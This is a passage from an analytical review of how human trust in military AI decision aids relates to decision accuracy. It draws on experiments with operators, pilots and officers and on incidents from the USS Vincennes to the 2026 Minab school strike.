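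Even if the added information did close the gap, participants may not have chosen better targets. The details could have helped them spot bad proposals, or made the AI's proposals more persuasive. To tell these apart, researchers would have to include some strikes that were clearly wrong and count how many people approved them. The same reader reports that approval was higher among men, political conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary, although none of these traits makes a proposed target more likely to be lawful.

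These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Holbrook and colleagues, whose participants reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed. That study had no human adviser, and participants might have followed one even more often. Cadets in the West Point study, however, followed an AI and a human analyst about equally often. Labelling an aircraft on a screen harms no one, whereas people deciding on a strike with heavy collateral damage may want a human to share responsibility for the intelligence.

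### Trained operators and sonar cues

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) studied both trust and accuracy in sonar operators, who search images of the sea floor for objects that could threaten ships. They recruited 41 active-duty personnel with formal training in this work and analysed data from 36 of them. The study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, took place at the Naval Health Research Center in San Diego.

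Operators searched real sonar images to which the researchers had added artificial targets. Each set of images contained five targets of the main type and five of other types. In most sessions, software drew a dashed circle around objects that might be of the main type, and operators accepted or rejected each one. The software missed some targets and circled some harmless objects, at rates similar to those of systems already in use.

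Each person stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four sessions, in the morning, in the early evening, after midnight and the next morning. They worked without the software in one of the first two sessions and used it in the other three. After each session with the software, they completed a 12-item questionnaire about their trust in it.

| | No cues, daytime | Cues, daytime | Cues, after midnight | Cues, next morning |
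|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main targets found | 78.7% | 79.4% | 80.5% | 78.3% |
| Right cues rejected | – | 21.7% | 17.4% | 19.4% |
| Wrong cues accepted | – | 26.8% | 21.2% | 23.1% |
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | – | 3.40 | 3.20 | 2.91 |

The operators accepted roughly four in five of the right cues and only about a quarter of the wrong ones, so they distinguished between them much better than the civilians did with the random robot. But the cues did not help them find more targets or reduce their false alarms. They also took longer on average with the cues, 103 minutes compared with 89, although the evidence for this difference is weak.

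One possible explanation is that the software mostly circled objects the operators would have judged correctly anyway. Operators rejected about 22 per cent of correct cues in the daytime, and without cues they missed about 21 per cent of the targets. We would expect such similar rates if operators judged each circled object as they would have unaided. The operators and the software also worked from the same sonar image, so the same targets may have been difficult for both.

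Each session had only five main targets, so the study could have missed an improvement of several percentage points. Smith and colleagues also withheld the software's hit and false-alarm rates for security reasons. Without those rates, nobody outside the project can calculate how many more targets the operators would have found by accepting more cues, or how many more false alarms they would have raised.

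Trust in the software fell by half a point between the daytime session and the next morning, but the operators found about as many targets and rejected about as many correct cues as before. Their acceptance of incorrect cues did not clearly change. This is the trust-accuracy paradox in reverse, and it means that surveying the operators' trust would have been a poor substitute for counting their decisions.

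Smith and colleagues attribute the drop in trust mainly to fatigue, but the tired sessions were also the later ones, so repeated experience of the software's mistakes could have caused the drop. The study also cannot show that the cues kept tired operators from making more mistakes, because everyone who worked at night had them. An earlier study by some of the same researchers suggests that tired operators did not need the cues to maintain their performance, since operators without them had also done so when short of sleep.

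Tiredness did affect the operators' confidence. By the last session, they had become more confident in their false alarms but no more confident in their correct detections. This could have serious consequences in real operations, where commanders use an operator's confidence rating to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object.

### What older experiments suggested

Researchers had seen similar problems with simpler automation. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated drone in which Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens found that people complied less with automated alerts when false alarms were common. In another, Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found that people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even if it was perfect on difficult ones. Cueing could also lead people to stop searching once they had found the object it pointed to and overlook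 a target the software had missed.

Other experiments found that imperfect cues could improve detection in military tasks. The systems tested were much less capable than current ones, so their error rates are weak evidence of what soldiers would do today. The experiments still suggest an explanation for the sonar results. An operator who has seen the software circle an obvious fish trap may doubt its next circle, even if it correctly identifies a faint object.

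### Pilots who judged each drone separately

A bad experience with one system could also damage trust in others like it. Engineers call this the pull-down effect, and it would be a problem for an air force that wants one pilot to supervise several drones. Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues tested for it with 13 experienced fighter pilots, some of them retired (Dolan, 2024, *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*).

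Each pilot flew six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones. The pilots reported any odd behaviour and chose one drone to attack a ground target. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios, and none did in the other two.

The faulty drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the others. Their trust attached to particular drones rather than to the group as a whole, which Lee and See call high functional specificity. The faulty drone did, however, increase the pilots' mental workload, and pilots reported less workload with drones they trusted more. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that they had different capabilities had no clear effect.

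Earlier studies had found the pull-down effect in the laboratory, so the pilots' experience may have helped them. But a study of only 13 people could easily miss a moderate effect, and Lyons says the result needs replication. The pilots could also see a drone misbehave, whereas an analyst usually gets no such sign that a classifier has mislabeled a vehicle.

Dolan reports the pilots' trust and workload but not their accuracy, such as how often they noticed the errors or avoided choosing the faulty drone for the attack. The study therefore suggests that experienced personnel can be careful about what they trust, but it does not show that this improved their decisions.

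### What officers say they would trust

Several surveys have asked military personnel about AI without giving them a task. In one, Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow studied what shapes American cadets' trust in military technologies that use AI (*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War*, 2024). They found that cadets trusted such systems in principle but had conservative views about how the military should use and oversee them. This fits the mix of enthusiasm and doubt among the cadets in the West Point experiment.

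*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the American military draws its future generals and admirals from this group. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war. Nine features of the technology varied at random, including its precision, its autonomy, the number of civilian casualties and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust in each version on a five-point scale, which Lushenko rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

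Officers' average trust rose with the AI's precision, from 0.59 at moderate precision to 0.62 at substantial and 0.70 at maximum. They also trusted AI more when humans kept some control, and more for gathering intelligence (0.68) or protecting forces (0.66) than for strikes. International regulation also raised their trust. Lushenko sees these results as evidence that military personnel do not defer to machines uncritically.

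The ratings appear to be considered opinions, since officers gave the same answer 87 per cent of the time when Lushenko repeated a description at the end of the survey. Their trust also rose with the system's stated precision, as calibrated trust should. But precision was only one of several influences. Although international regulation might make a system safer, it does not by itself make a given recommendation more likely to be right. Two officers could therefore have sensible reasons for rating their trust in equally accurate systems differently, and neither rating would predict how well the officer would use the advice.

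The descriptions also told officers how precise the AI was, how many civilians had died and how much the AI had contributed to the mission, none of which they would know when they had to decide. An officer using a real system has to judge before a strike whether the particular recommendation is wrong, and learns the outcome only afterwards, if at all.

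## What raises trust, and whether it improves decisions

The officers in Lushenko's survey said they would trust an AI more if it were more precise. But when people use an AI, their trust also depends on things that reveal little about its precision, such as how recently it made a mistake or how well it explains itself. Few experiments on these factors measure both trust and the accuracy of people's decisions.

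Under the formula for team accuracy, a feature can improve decisions in three ways. It can make the AI's advice more accurate, get people to follow a good adviser more often, or widen the gap between how often they follow right and wrong advice. Some features raise trust without doing any of these.

### More accurate recommendations

People trust an AI more when it is more accurate, provided they can see the results. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people fly missions in an F-16 simulator while directing four uncrewed combat aircraft. Half of the participants were experienced military pilots, and the others had little or no flying experience. Both authors work for CAE USA, which sells military training and simulation and funded the study.

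Each participant flew four missions against enemy air defences. In each mission, they had to tell real targets from decoys among five suspected sites. A tablet in the cockpit combined sensor readings from the uncrewed aircraft into a confidence score for each site, and a score above 80 per cent counted as a recommendation to attack. The researchers made some of the scores misleading. Participants could check a score against each aircraft's readings, and after each decision they learned whether they had been right.

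Participants also rated their trust from 1 to 5 throughout the mission. Their ratings averaged 3.82 in the missions where most or all recommendations were right, and 2.37 where most or all were wrong. In the missions with more accurate recommendations, participants followed the recommendations more often and identified more sites correctly.

This does not show that trust improved their decisions. Better recommendations would have raised accuracy even if participants had followed them only as often as the bad ones. Scielzo and Lin found no significant correlation between correct identifications and the trust ratings participants gave during missions, but they did find one (0.41) with a trust questionnaire given after each mission. However, the 0.41 figure pooled missions with good and bad recommendations, and good recommendations would have raised both trust and accuracy. The paper's conclusion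 that higher trust led to higher performance therefore goes beyond its evidence.

Scielzo and Lin also conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. Participants trusted the system more in a mission where the first three recommendations were right and the last two wrong than in one with the opposite order. But the more trusted mission also had more right recommendations, and an average over a whole mission mostly reflects what happened during most of it. (The paper's design table and its text disagree about which recommendations were wrong in two of the missions. The trust ratings fit the text better.)

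### When an error comes, and how serious it is

To test whether the order of errors matters, researchers have to keep the number of errors the same. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) did this with 364 people recruited online. Their paper, *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, appeared at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

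Participants played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children. Each saw an AI classify 14 images, making either no errors or one error at the beginning, at the end or at a random point. The error was always a false alarm, either mild or severe, in which the AI flagged something harmless as dangerous. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after the last image.

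A severe error at the end lowered trust the most. Trust averaged 2.72 after a severe final error and 3.35 after a mild one, although both classifiers got 13 of the 14 images right. In the military task, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. As one participant put it, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

In the social media task, the same comparison showed a drop of 0.55 points, which was not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues conclude that people are less forgiving when the stakes are higher. The evidence is weak because each of the 16 conditions had only about 23 participants and the overall analysis showed no significant difference between the two tasks.

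People have good reason to consider severity, since whether to follow an AI depends on how much harm its mistakes do. Where a single error falls in the sequence should matter less unless conditions are changing, which they were not in this experiment. If they were, an analyst who saw a classifier fail on the latest image might reasonably suspect that the enemy had started using a new kind of decoy.

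Participants made no decisions of their own, so the study cannot show how the lost trust would have affected decisions. The formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose an operator is right 75 per cent of the time and a classifier 93 per cent. If one bad error leads the operator to switch to the classifier's answer in 60 per cent of disagreements instead of 80, team accuracy falls by 3.6 percentage points. Freel and colleagues also warn that designers could exploit the effect by arranging for a session to end on a success. A force that judges software by a supplier's demonstration should therefore choose the order of the test cases itself.

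### Fast advice and slow advice

An AI's speed may affect whether people look for themselves before following it. In the 2026 experiment by Baker and colleagues, seventeen people used two AIs in the virtual-reality drone task described earlier, with 2.5 seconds to answer. The less accurate AI marked objects instantly, while the more accurate one took roughly 0.9 to 1.6 seconds.

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
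|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy | 78% | 90% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| People's accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| People's accuracy overall (calculated) | 79% | 87% |

People were about eight points more accurate with the slow AI. Roughly half of this gain came from the AI making fewer errors, and the rest came from people responding better to its cues, whether right or wrong.

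Baker and colleagues attribute the better responses to the delay, which gave people time to form their own impression first. They argue that people complied with the instant AI by reflex. This is plausible, but some participants may have answered before the slow cue arrived. People may also have noticed that one AI was more reliable and treated it differently. To separate speed from accuracy, researchers would need to add a fast AI that is right 90 per cent of the time and a slow one that is right 78 per cent.

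The paper also describes its design inconsistently. It says in one place that all six blocks of trials took place in simulated darkness and differed only in the AI, and in another that blocks of low and high workload alternated. Although "trust" appears in the title, the researchers did not measure it.

In the reported simulations, eight-person teams were right 100 per cent of the time when the slow AI was wrong and 74 per cent of the time when the fast AI was wrong. But the slow AI was wrong in only about 15 of each person's 150 trials with it, so the 100 per cent figure is based on very few cases.

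### Why a fluent explanation persuades

The way an AI presents its advice can make people rely on it more, even when the advice stays the same. In Holbrook and colleagues' drone mission, people relied slightly more on the more humanlike robots for this reason. Explanations written by language models can increase reliance further, because a model can produce an equally fluent explanation for a wrong prediction as for a right one.

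*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), led from the US Army Research Laboratory, tested such explanations. The researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to state a prediction before explaining it, so each explanation supported whatever the model had already predicted. Readers may take a clear and confident argument as a sign that the model is reliable on the subject. But if its arguments are equally clear when its predictions are wrong, readers can't use that clarity to judge whether a prediction is correct.

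A convincing explanation is evidence for an AI's label only if the AI gives such explanations less often when it is wrong than when it is right. Suppose an AI labels 75 of 100 vehicles correctly, and gives convincing explanations for 60 of the right labels and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Of those 80 labels, 60 are right, which is 75 per cent, the same as for all 100. If it gave convincing explanations for only ten of the wrong labels, 60 out of 70 would be right, or about 86 per cent.

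Marusich and colleagues had 320 people predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a class. The model was right roughly 67 to 76 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its prediction, while others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each decision, they learned whether they had been right.

Explanations made people follow the AI more often, most clearly in the neutral style, but did not significantly change their accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although people in every group still followed right predictions more often than wrong ones. The extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared.

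Following an AI more often can still improve decisions if the AI is usually right, as it did in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. The 240 participants judged whether used cars were reasonably priced. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points, mainly because participants followed correct advice more often.

In the same experiment, the AI judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. Some participants saw all three verdicts, while others saw only the combined one. Seeing that the photographs and specifications led to the same verdict also made people follow the advice more, even though the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not these verdicts agreed. Seeing a conflict did not change people's decisions.

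In a real system, agreement between two sensors may well be informative, but much less so if the same decoy can fool both. An interface that shows an analyst "radar and video agree" should therefore also show how often the system is right when the two agree.

### Explanations that people can check

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations helped people catch errors on logic questions from the American law school admission test, but not on visual puzzles.

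In one visual study, 27 students solved puzzles in three stages. They were right 37.0 per cent of the time on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence stayed about the same when they saw the answer, but the explanation raised it without improving their accuracy.

For the logic questions, the researchers divided 80 students into four groups of 20. Each student answered ten questions, and the AI was right on six of them. The table compares students who saw only the AI's answer with those who also saw its explanation.

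| | Answer only | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Wrong answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

Explanations improved both discrimination and accuracy in this study. Students who saw them did much better than the AI alone, which scored 60 per cent. Explanations written by human experts helped less. Students who saw those were 55.5 per cent accurate, but they did not report significantly less trust in the AI.

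One likely reason for the difference between the tasks is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question step by step, while a verbal description is harder to check against a visual pattern. But the tasks also used different AI models, so the quality of the explanations may have mattered too. The groups were small, and even with explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

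Links to evidence may similarly help by giving people something to check besides the model's own argument. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on a language model, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

Most identification work is visual, so the logic result may not carry over to analysts. Cohen, Feng and colleagues also tried heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the AI's answer. On the visual puzzles, heatmaps helped people no more than the answer alone. Ahn and colleagues found no robust benefit from explanations in their speed-dating experiments. *Black Box Warfare* found that added information changed how many strikes people approved, but did not show whether they chose better targets.

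### Stated confidence and stated weaknesses

An AI can tell people how likely its answer is to be right instead of arguing for it. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Army Research Office, compared several ways of doing this. Its 272 participants predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right in 80 per cent of the 40 cases, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

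| What participants saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, and a statement that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction, and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Prediction, and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers produced the last kind of information by training a second, simpler model on the AI's mistakes. This model sorted people into groups and showed participants how often the AI had been right about each group.

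Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI, whom the researchers recruited separately rather than assigning at random. Stating the overall accuracy made people follow the AI more but did not clearly make them more accurate. People cannot use a single figure for all cases to decide which predictions to reject.

Information about each case roughly doubled people's odds of following right advice. Its effect on wrong advice depended on whether it was accurate. By design, half of the AI's errors came with a low confidence figure and half with a misleadingly high one. People's odds of following an error fell by about 40 per cent when the figure was low and nearly tripled when it was high. These effects largely offset each other, so most of the gain in accuracy came from people following right advice more often.

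Participants in the four AI groups reported about the same trust, so no one could have used their trust ratings to identify the displays that helped. In the 2020 experiment described earlier, by contrast, confidence figures raised trust but not accuracy.

Confidence figures can help only if they are lower when the AI is wrong. In the logic study by Cohen, Feng and colleagues, the AI often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers, and students who saw these probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer.

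### Machines that assess themselves

An image classifier usually gives each possible label a probability and picks the most probable one. Engineers often treat that probability as the classifier's confidence, although it may be high even when the label is wrong. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) instead trained a second network to predict whether the classifier's label was correct. They call this machine self-assessment.

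They tested it on 16 engineers and scientists at their own research company, HRL Laboratories. Each person worked with two classifiers that were both right about 80 per cent of the time. One used the ordinary probability as its confidence, and the other used self-assessment. For each of 50 pictures of animals and vehicles, the classifier indicated whether help was needed. The person then had five seconds to decide whether to label the picture or leave it to the classifier. They saw the classifier's label only after deciding.

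The table gives the averages for the first eight participants.

| | Ordinary probability | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that people let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times people took over unnecessarily | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

Trust in the self-assessing classifier was about 34 per cent higher. In a second round with eight other people, it was about 52 per cent higher, and accuracy improved again. Trust, discrimination and accuracy all rose, even though the classifier itself was no more accurate. People had a better sense of when it was likely to fail, which helped them step in at the right times.

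The task suited this approach unusually well because almost anyone can tell a ship from a deer, so a request for help usually led to a correct label. An analyst asked by a classifier to identify a blurred vehicle at night may not know the answer either. Warmsley and colleagues also acknowledge that no known method guarantees accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations, where an analyst would need it most.

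### Seeing the situation before the advice

People can also judge advice better if they know the conditions in which the AI tends to fail. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Everyone saw charts describing the planned landing and made an initial decision before seeing the AI's advice. Some participants first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry.

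In one experiment with 90 people, the AI was right 60 per cent of the time and failed only in certain weather, a pattern the researchers did not disclose. Participants who had seen the weather conditions agreed with its wrong advice significantly less often, but still agreed with it about 40 per cent of the time. Seeing the conditions made the task more demanding and did not significantly change their trust in the AI.

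In another experiment, where the AI was always right, the extra information improved people's initial decisions. It did not significantly improve their final decisions, because people who lacked the information changed their minds after seeing the AI's advice. Knowing the situation therefore mattered most when the AI could be wrong.

This information may have helped participants learn when the AI fails, or it may have helped them judge the landing for themselves. The study cannot separate these two effects, but either would be useful to a military force. An analyst who knows that there is fog over a road is more likely to judge both the image and the classifier correctly.

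### Cues that appear only when needed

Reading a confidence figure for every case takes effort. Adaptive calibration is meant to reduce that effort by showing a cue only when a person seems to trust the AI too much or too little. The system estimates how likely it is to be right and how much the person trusts it. If the two don't match, it shows a cue such as a warning, a confidence figure or a request for help. For example, a vehicle classifier might show no cues by day but warn an analyst who keeps accepting its labels after dark, when it is less accurate.

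Warmsley and colleagues review earlier systems of this kind. Okamura and Yamada's system showed cues only when it detected over-trust or under-trust, and this improved team performance. Fukuchi and Yamada's system predicted whether a cue would make the person more likely to rely on the AI, and used this prediction to decide when to show one. It needed fewer cues while avoiding over-reliance and under-reliance.

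Warmsley and colleagues' system was also adaptive. In the first round, the classifier asked for help when its confidence fell below a threshold that started at 50 per cent. The threshold dropped by five points if the person ignored a request, so the classifier asked less often, and rose by five points if the person took over without a request. In the second round, one model predicted the person's trust and another used that prediction to decide when to ask. Both classifiers adapted in these ways, so the experiment shows the benefit of self-assessment but does not show whether adaptation helped.

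The threshold rule could also backfire, because a tired analyst who ignores justified requests for help would receive fewer requests when the analyst needs more.

Trust is also hard to estimate. The model in the second round used the classifier's record of right and wrong answers on earlier images, which a system in the field would often lack. Asking people to rate their trust takes their attention. In the combat-aircraft study, a tablet blinked if a participant had not given a rating for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin also tried a wristband, hoping that heart rate could one day indicate trust, but the simulator's metal shell blocked much of the signal. The difference they found around events likely to affect trust was tiny compared with the normal variation.

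Unreliable cues can also make calibration worse, as Warmsley and colleagues note, citing a 2001 study by Yeh and Wickens. Overconfident errors had a similar effect in Behzad and colleagues' experiment. An adaptive system would show fewer cues, which would make a wrong one more noticeable.

### Effects on trust, discrimination and accuracy

In the table below, an empty cell means the researchers did not measure that effect, and "no clear change" means any difference was not statistically significant. For the three features from Behzad and colleagues, the accuracy column compares people with and without the AI. For the logic questions, the trust column compares the AI's explanations with the experts' explanations and with probabilities.

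| Feature | Study | Trust | Discrimination | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate recommendations | Scielzo and Lin | Higher | | Higher |
| Severe error at the end | Freel and colleagues | Lower | | |
| Slower but more accurate AI | Baker and colleagues | | Better | Higher |
| Explanations of predictions about people | Marusich and colleagues | | Possibly worse | No clear change |
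| Explanations of answers to logic questions | Cohen, Feng and colleagues | No clear change | Better | Higher |
| Stated overall accuracy | Behzad and colleagues | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Stated confidence in each prediction | Behzad and colleagues | No clear change | Better, except when the AI was overconfident | Higher |
| Stated accuracy for similar cases | Behzad and colleagues | No clear change | Better, except when the AI was overconfident | Higher |
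| Machine self-assessment | Warmsley and colleagues | Higher | Better | Higher |
| Information about the situation, with an AI that was sometimes wrong | Srivastava and colleagues | No clear change | Better | Higher when the AI was wrong |

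## What incidents and military policy say about trust

Public debate about military AI draws more on a few deadly mistakes than on experiments, and writers often cite those mistakes as proof that operators trust machines too much. Judging that claim requires knowing what information the system gave the operators, what they did with it, and how much they trusted the system. Investigators can usually recover the system's output from recordings and some of the operators' actions from testimony, but they almost never have a measurement of trust.

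### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays the results to the crew. The crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter.

Writers have described this mistake in opposite ways. The political scientist P. W. Singer presents it as a case of a crew trusting the computer over the hard data. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found instead that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on the aircraft's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was flying slowly and climbing, but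 the crew concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter.

The F-14 identification is harder to explain. Aircraft answer radar queries with coded radio signals, and Mode II codes are for military use. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports that the ship's data tapes show the airliner continuously sending an ordinary Mode III code, while the crew reported a Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s. An operator may have left the receiving equipment trained on the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. In that case, the signal would have been real, but a person would have attached it to the wrong plane. Anyone who later relied on the label "F-14" was relying on a colleague's mistake, even if they read it on a screen.

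This is weak evidence of automation bias. It isn't evidence of distrust either, because someone can fully trust an altitude reading and still misread it. The crew was fighting Iranian patrol boats at the time. The ship destroyed the airliner only seven minutes after first detecting it, and the captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds of that to decide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. A display that made it obvious the airliner was climbing might have helped more than any change in the crew's trust.

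### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. The software had misclassified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

The crew that fired on the Tornado relied on the wrong classification, but had little other information. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, so the crew did not receive the signal that would have contradicted the classification. In the F/A-18 case, it is unclear whether anyone relied on the system's advice. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes an officer ordering the launchers to be made ready while the system was in an automatic mode. The system then fired by itself.

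The Patriot case comes closest to being evidence about trust. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust its software. That finding describes their training but doesn't show whether they came to trust the software.

The task force also explained that the army had trained them that way because a battery facing a heavy missile attack has no time for people to check each target. Patriot did well against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged in 2003, but coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that campaign, more than 4,000 for every missile. As with the rocket-launcher detector described earlier, false targets could outnumber real ones even if Patriot very rarely misclassified aircraft. The level of trust that suited a missile barrage was therefore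 dangerous over Iraq, even though the software was the same.

### The disputed reports on Lavender

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli military used in Gaza. Citing six unnamed intelligence officers, Abraham reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers reportedly received permission to use its lists after a check of a sample found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

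The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Because the two sides disagree about what the software produced and how people used it, outsiders cannot calculate how accurate the software or its users were.

Later writers have sometimes made the figures look firmer than they are. *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) lists a false-positive rate of 10 to 20 per cent for Lavender. The 10 per cent in Abraham's report is the share of marked people who were not militants, whereas a false-positive rate usually means the share of civilians whom a system wrongly flags. A 10 per cent rate among Gaza's more than half a million adult men would have produced some 50,000 false flags, more than the 37,000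 people reportedly marked in all.

If the officers' accounts are right, they relied on the AI to an extreme degree, because a check that only confirms the target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a civilian man. It is less clear how much they trusted it. One officer told *The Guardian* of having more trust in a statistical mechanism than in a soldier who had just lost a friend, but others may have approved names quickly because commanders wanted more targets. Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* repeats reports that Israel's targeting systems helped analysts go from producing about 50 targets a year to as many as 100 a day. At that pace, an officer who distrusted the software might have behaved much like one who trusted it.

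### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest public account is a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials, some of them directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

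The error began before any software made a recommendation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* repeats a *New York Times* finding that targeting officials used imagery about seven years old that did not show the school.

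Personnel then entered the site, with its outdated classification, into the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data. The site was among the targets recommended for the first day. This account does not establish whether Maven's software selected or ranked the site, or whether staff did so while using Maven to manage their list. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* states that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped to generate and prioritise targets during the war, but this does not show whether it did so for this site.

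The officials said that some personnel at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence. The officials could not explain why. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

This expectation is closer to trust than anything in the Vincennes record, but it concerned a function that Maven apparently did not have. Suppose 20 of 1,000 potential targets are out of date. If the software does not check for this, the lack of a warning is no evidence that a target is current, and 2 per cent of the unflagged targets are out of date. If it did check, and caught 15 of the 20 without any false alarms, only five of the remaining 985 (about 0.5 per cent) would be out of date. Users who wrongly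 assume that the software checks will treat the first situation as if it were the second, which is an error of omission as described earlier.

Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some. Users now have a better reason to expect warnings, but they may also check less themselves, so the function's benefit depends on how many sites with outdated intelligence it misses.

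The officials also gave causes other than overreliance. The order for an overwhelming first strike had left less time to finalise targets, and US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours. With Maven, work on target lists that had once taken hours took several minutes. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent across several teams, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Planners without Maven might also have struck the school if they had used the same database and faced the same deadline.

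The Pentagon has not published its findings. In October 2026, unnamed sources said that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Officials had described the report as all but complete for several months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was ongoing. Whether the report is complete matters because a provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final version within 30 days of its completion. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, because the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

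### Why incidents cannot settle the paradox

None of these cases tests whether greater trust makes decisions more accurate. Before the mistakes, nobody asked the operators how much they trusted the system. Testimony afterwards is a poor substitute, because people facing blame may have reason to say they trusted the software, and its maker has reason to fault them for doing so.

Even reliable trust ratings from each incident would not show whether relying on a system reduces errors overall, because inquiries follow disasters and rarely examine correct decisions. Suppose analysts working alone would mislabel 150 of 1,000 vehicles, while a classifier would mislabel 50. Analysts who followed every label from the classifier would make two-thirds fewer errors. But reliance would look disastrous to an investigator who studied only the remaining 50, because someone had followed wrong advice in every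 case.

Mistakes from too little reliance are also harder to see. If an analyst overrules a correct warning and a launcher escapes, the force may never find out, or may blame the later attack solely on the enemy. A civilian death caused by following wrong advice is much more likely to attract journalists and investigators, as it should. The public record will therefore contain far more evidence of misuse than of disuse, however often each occurs.

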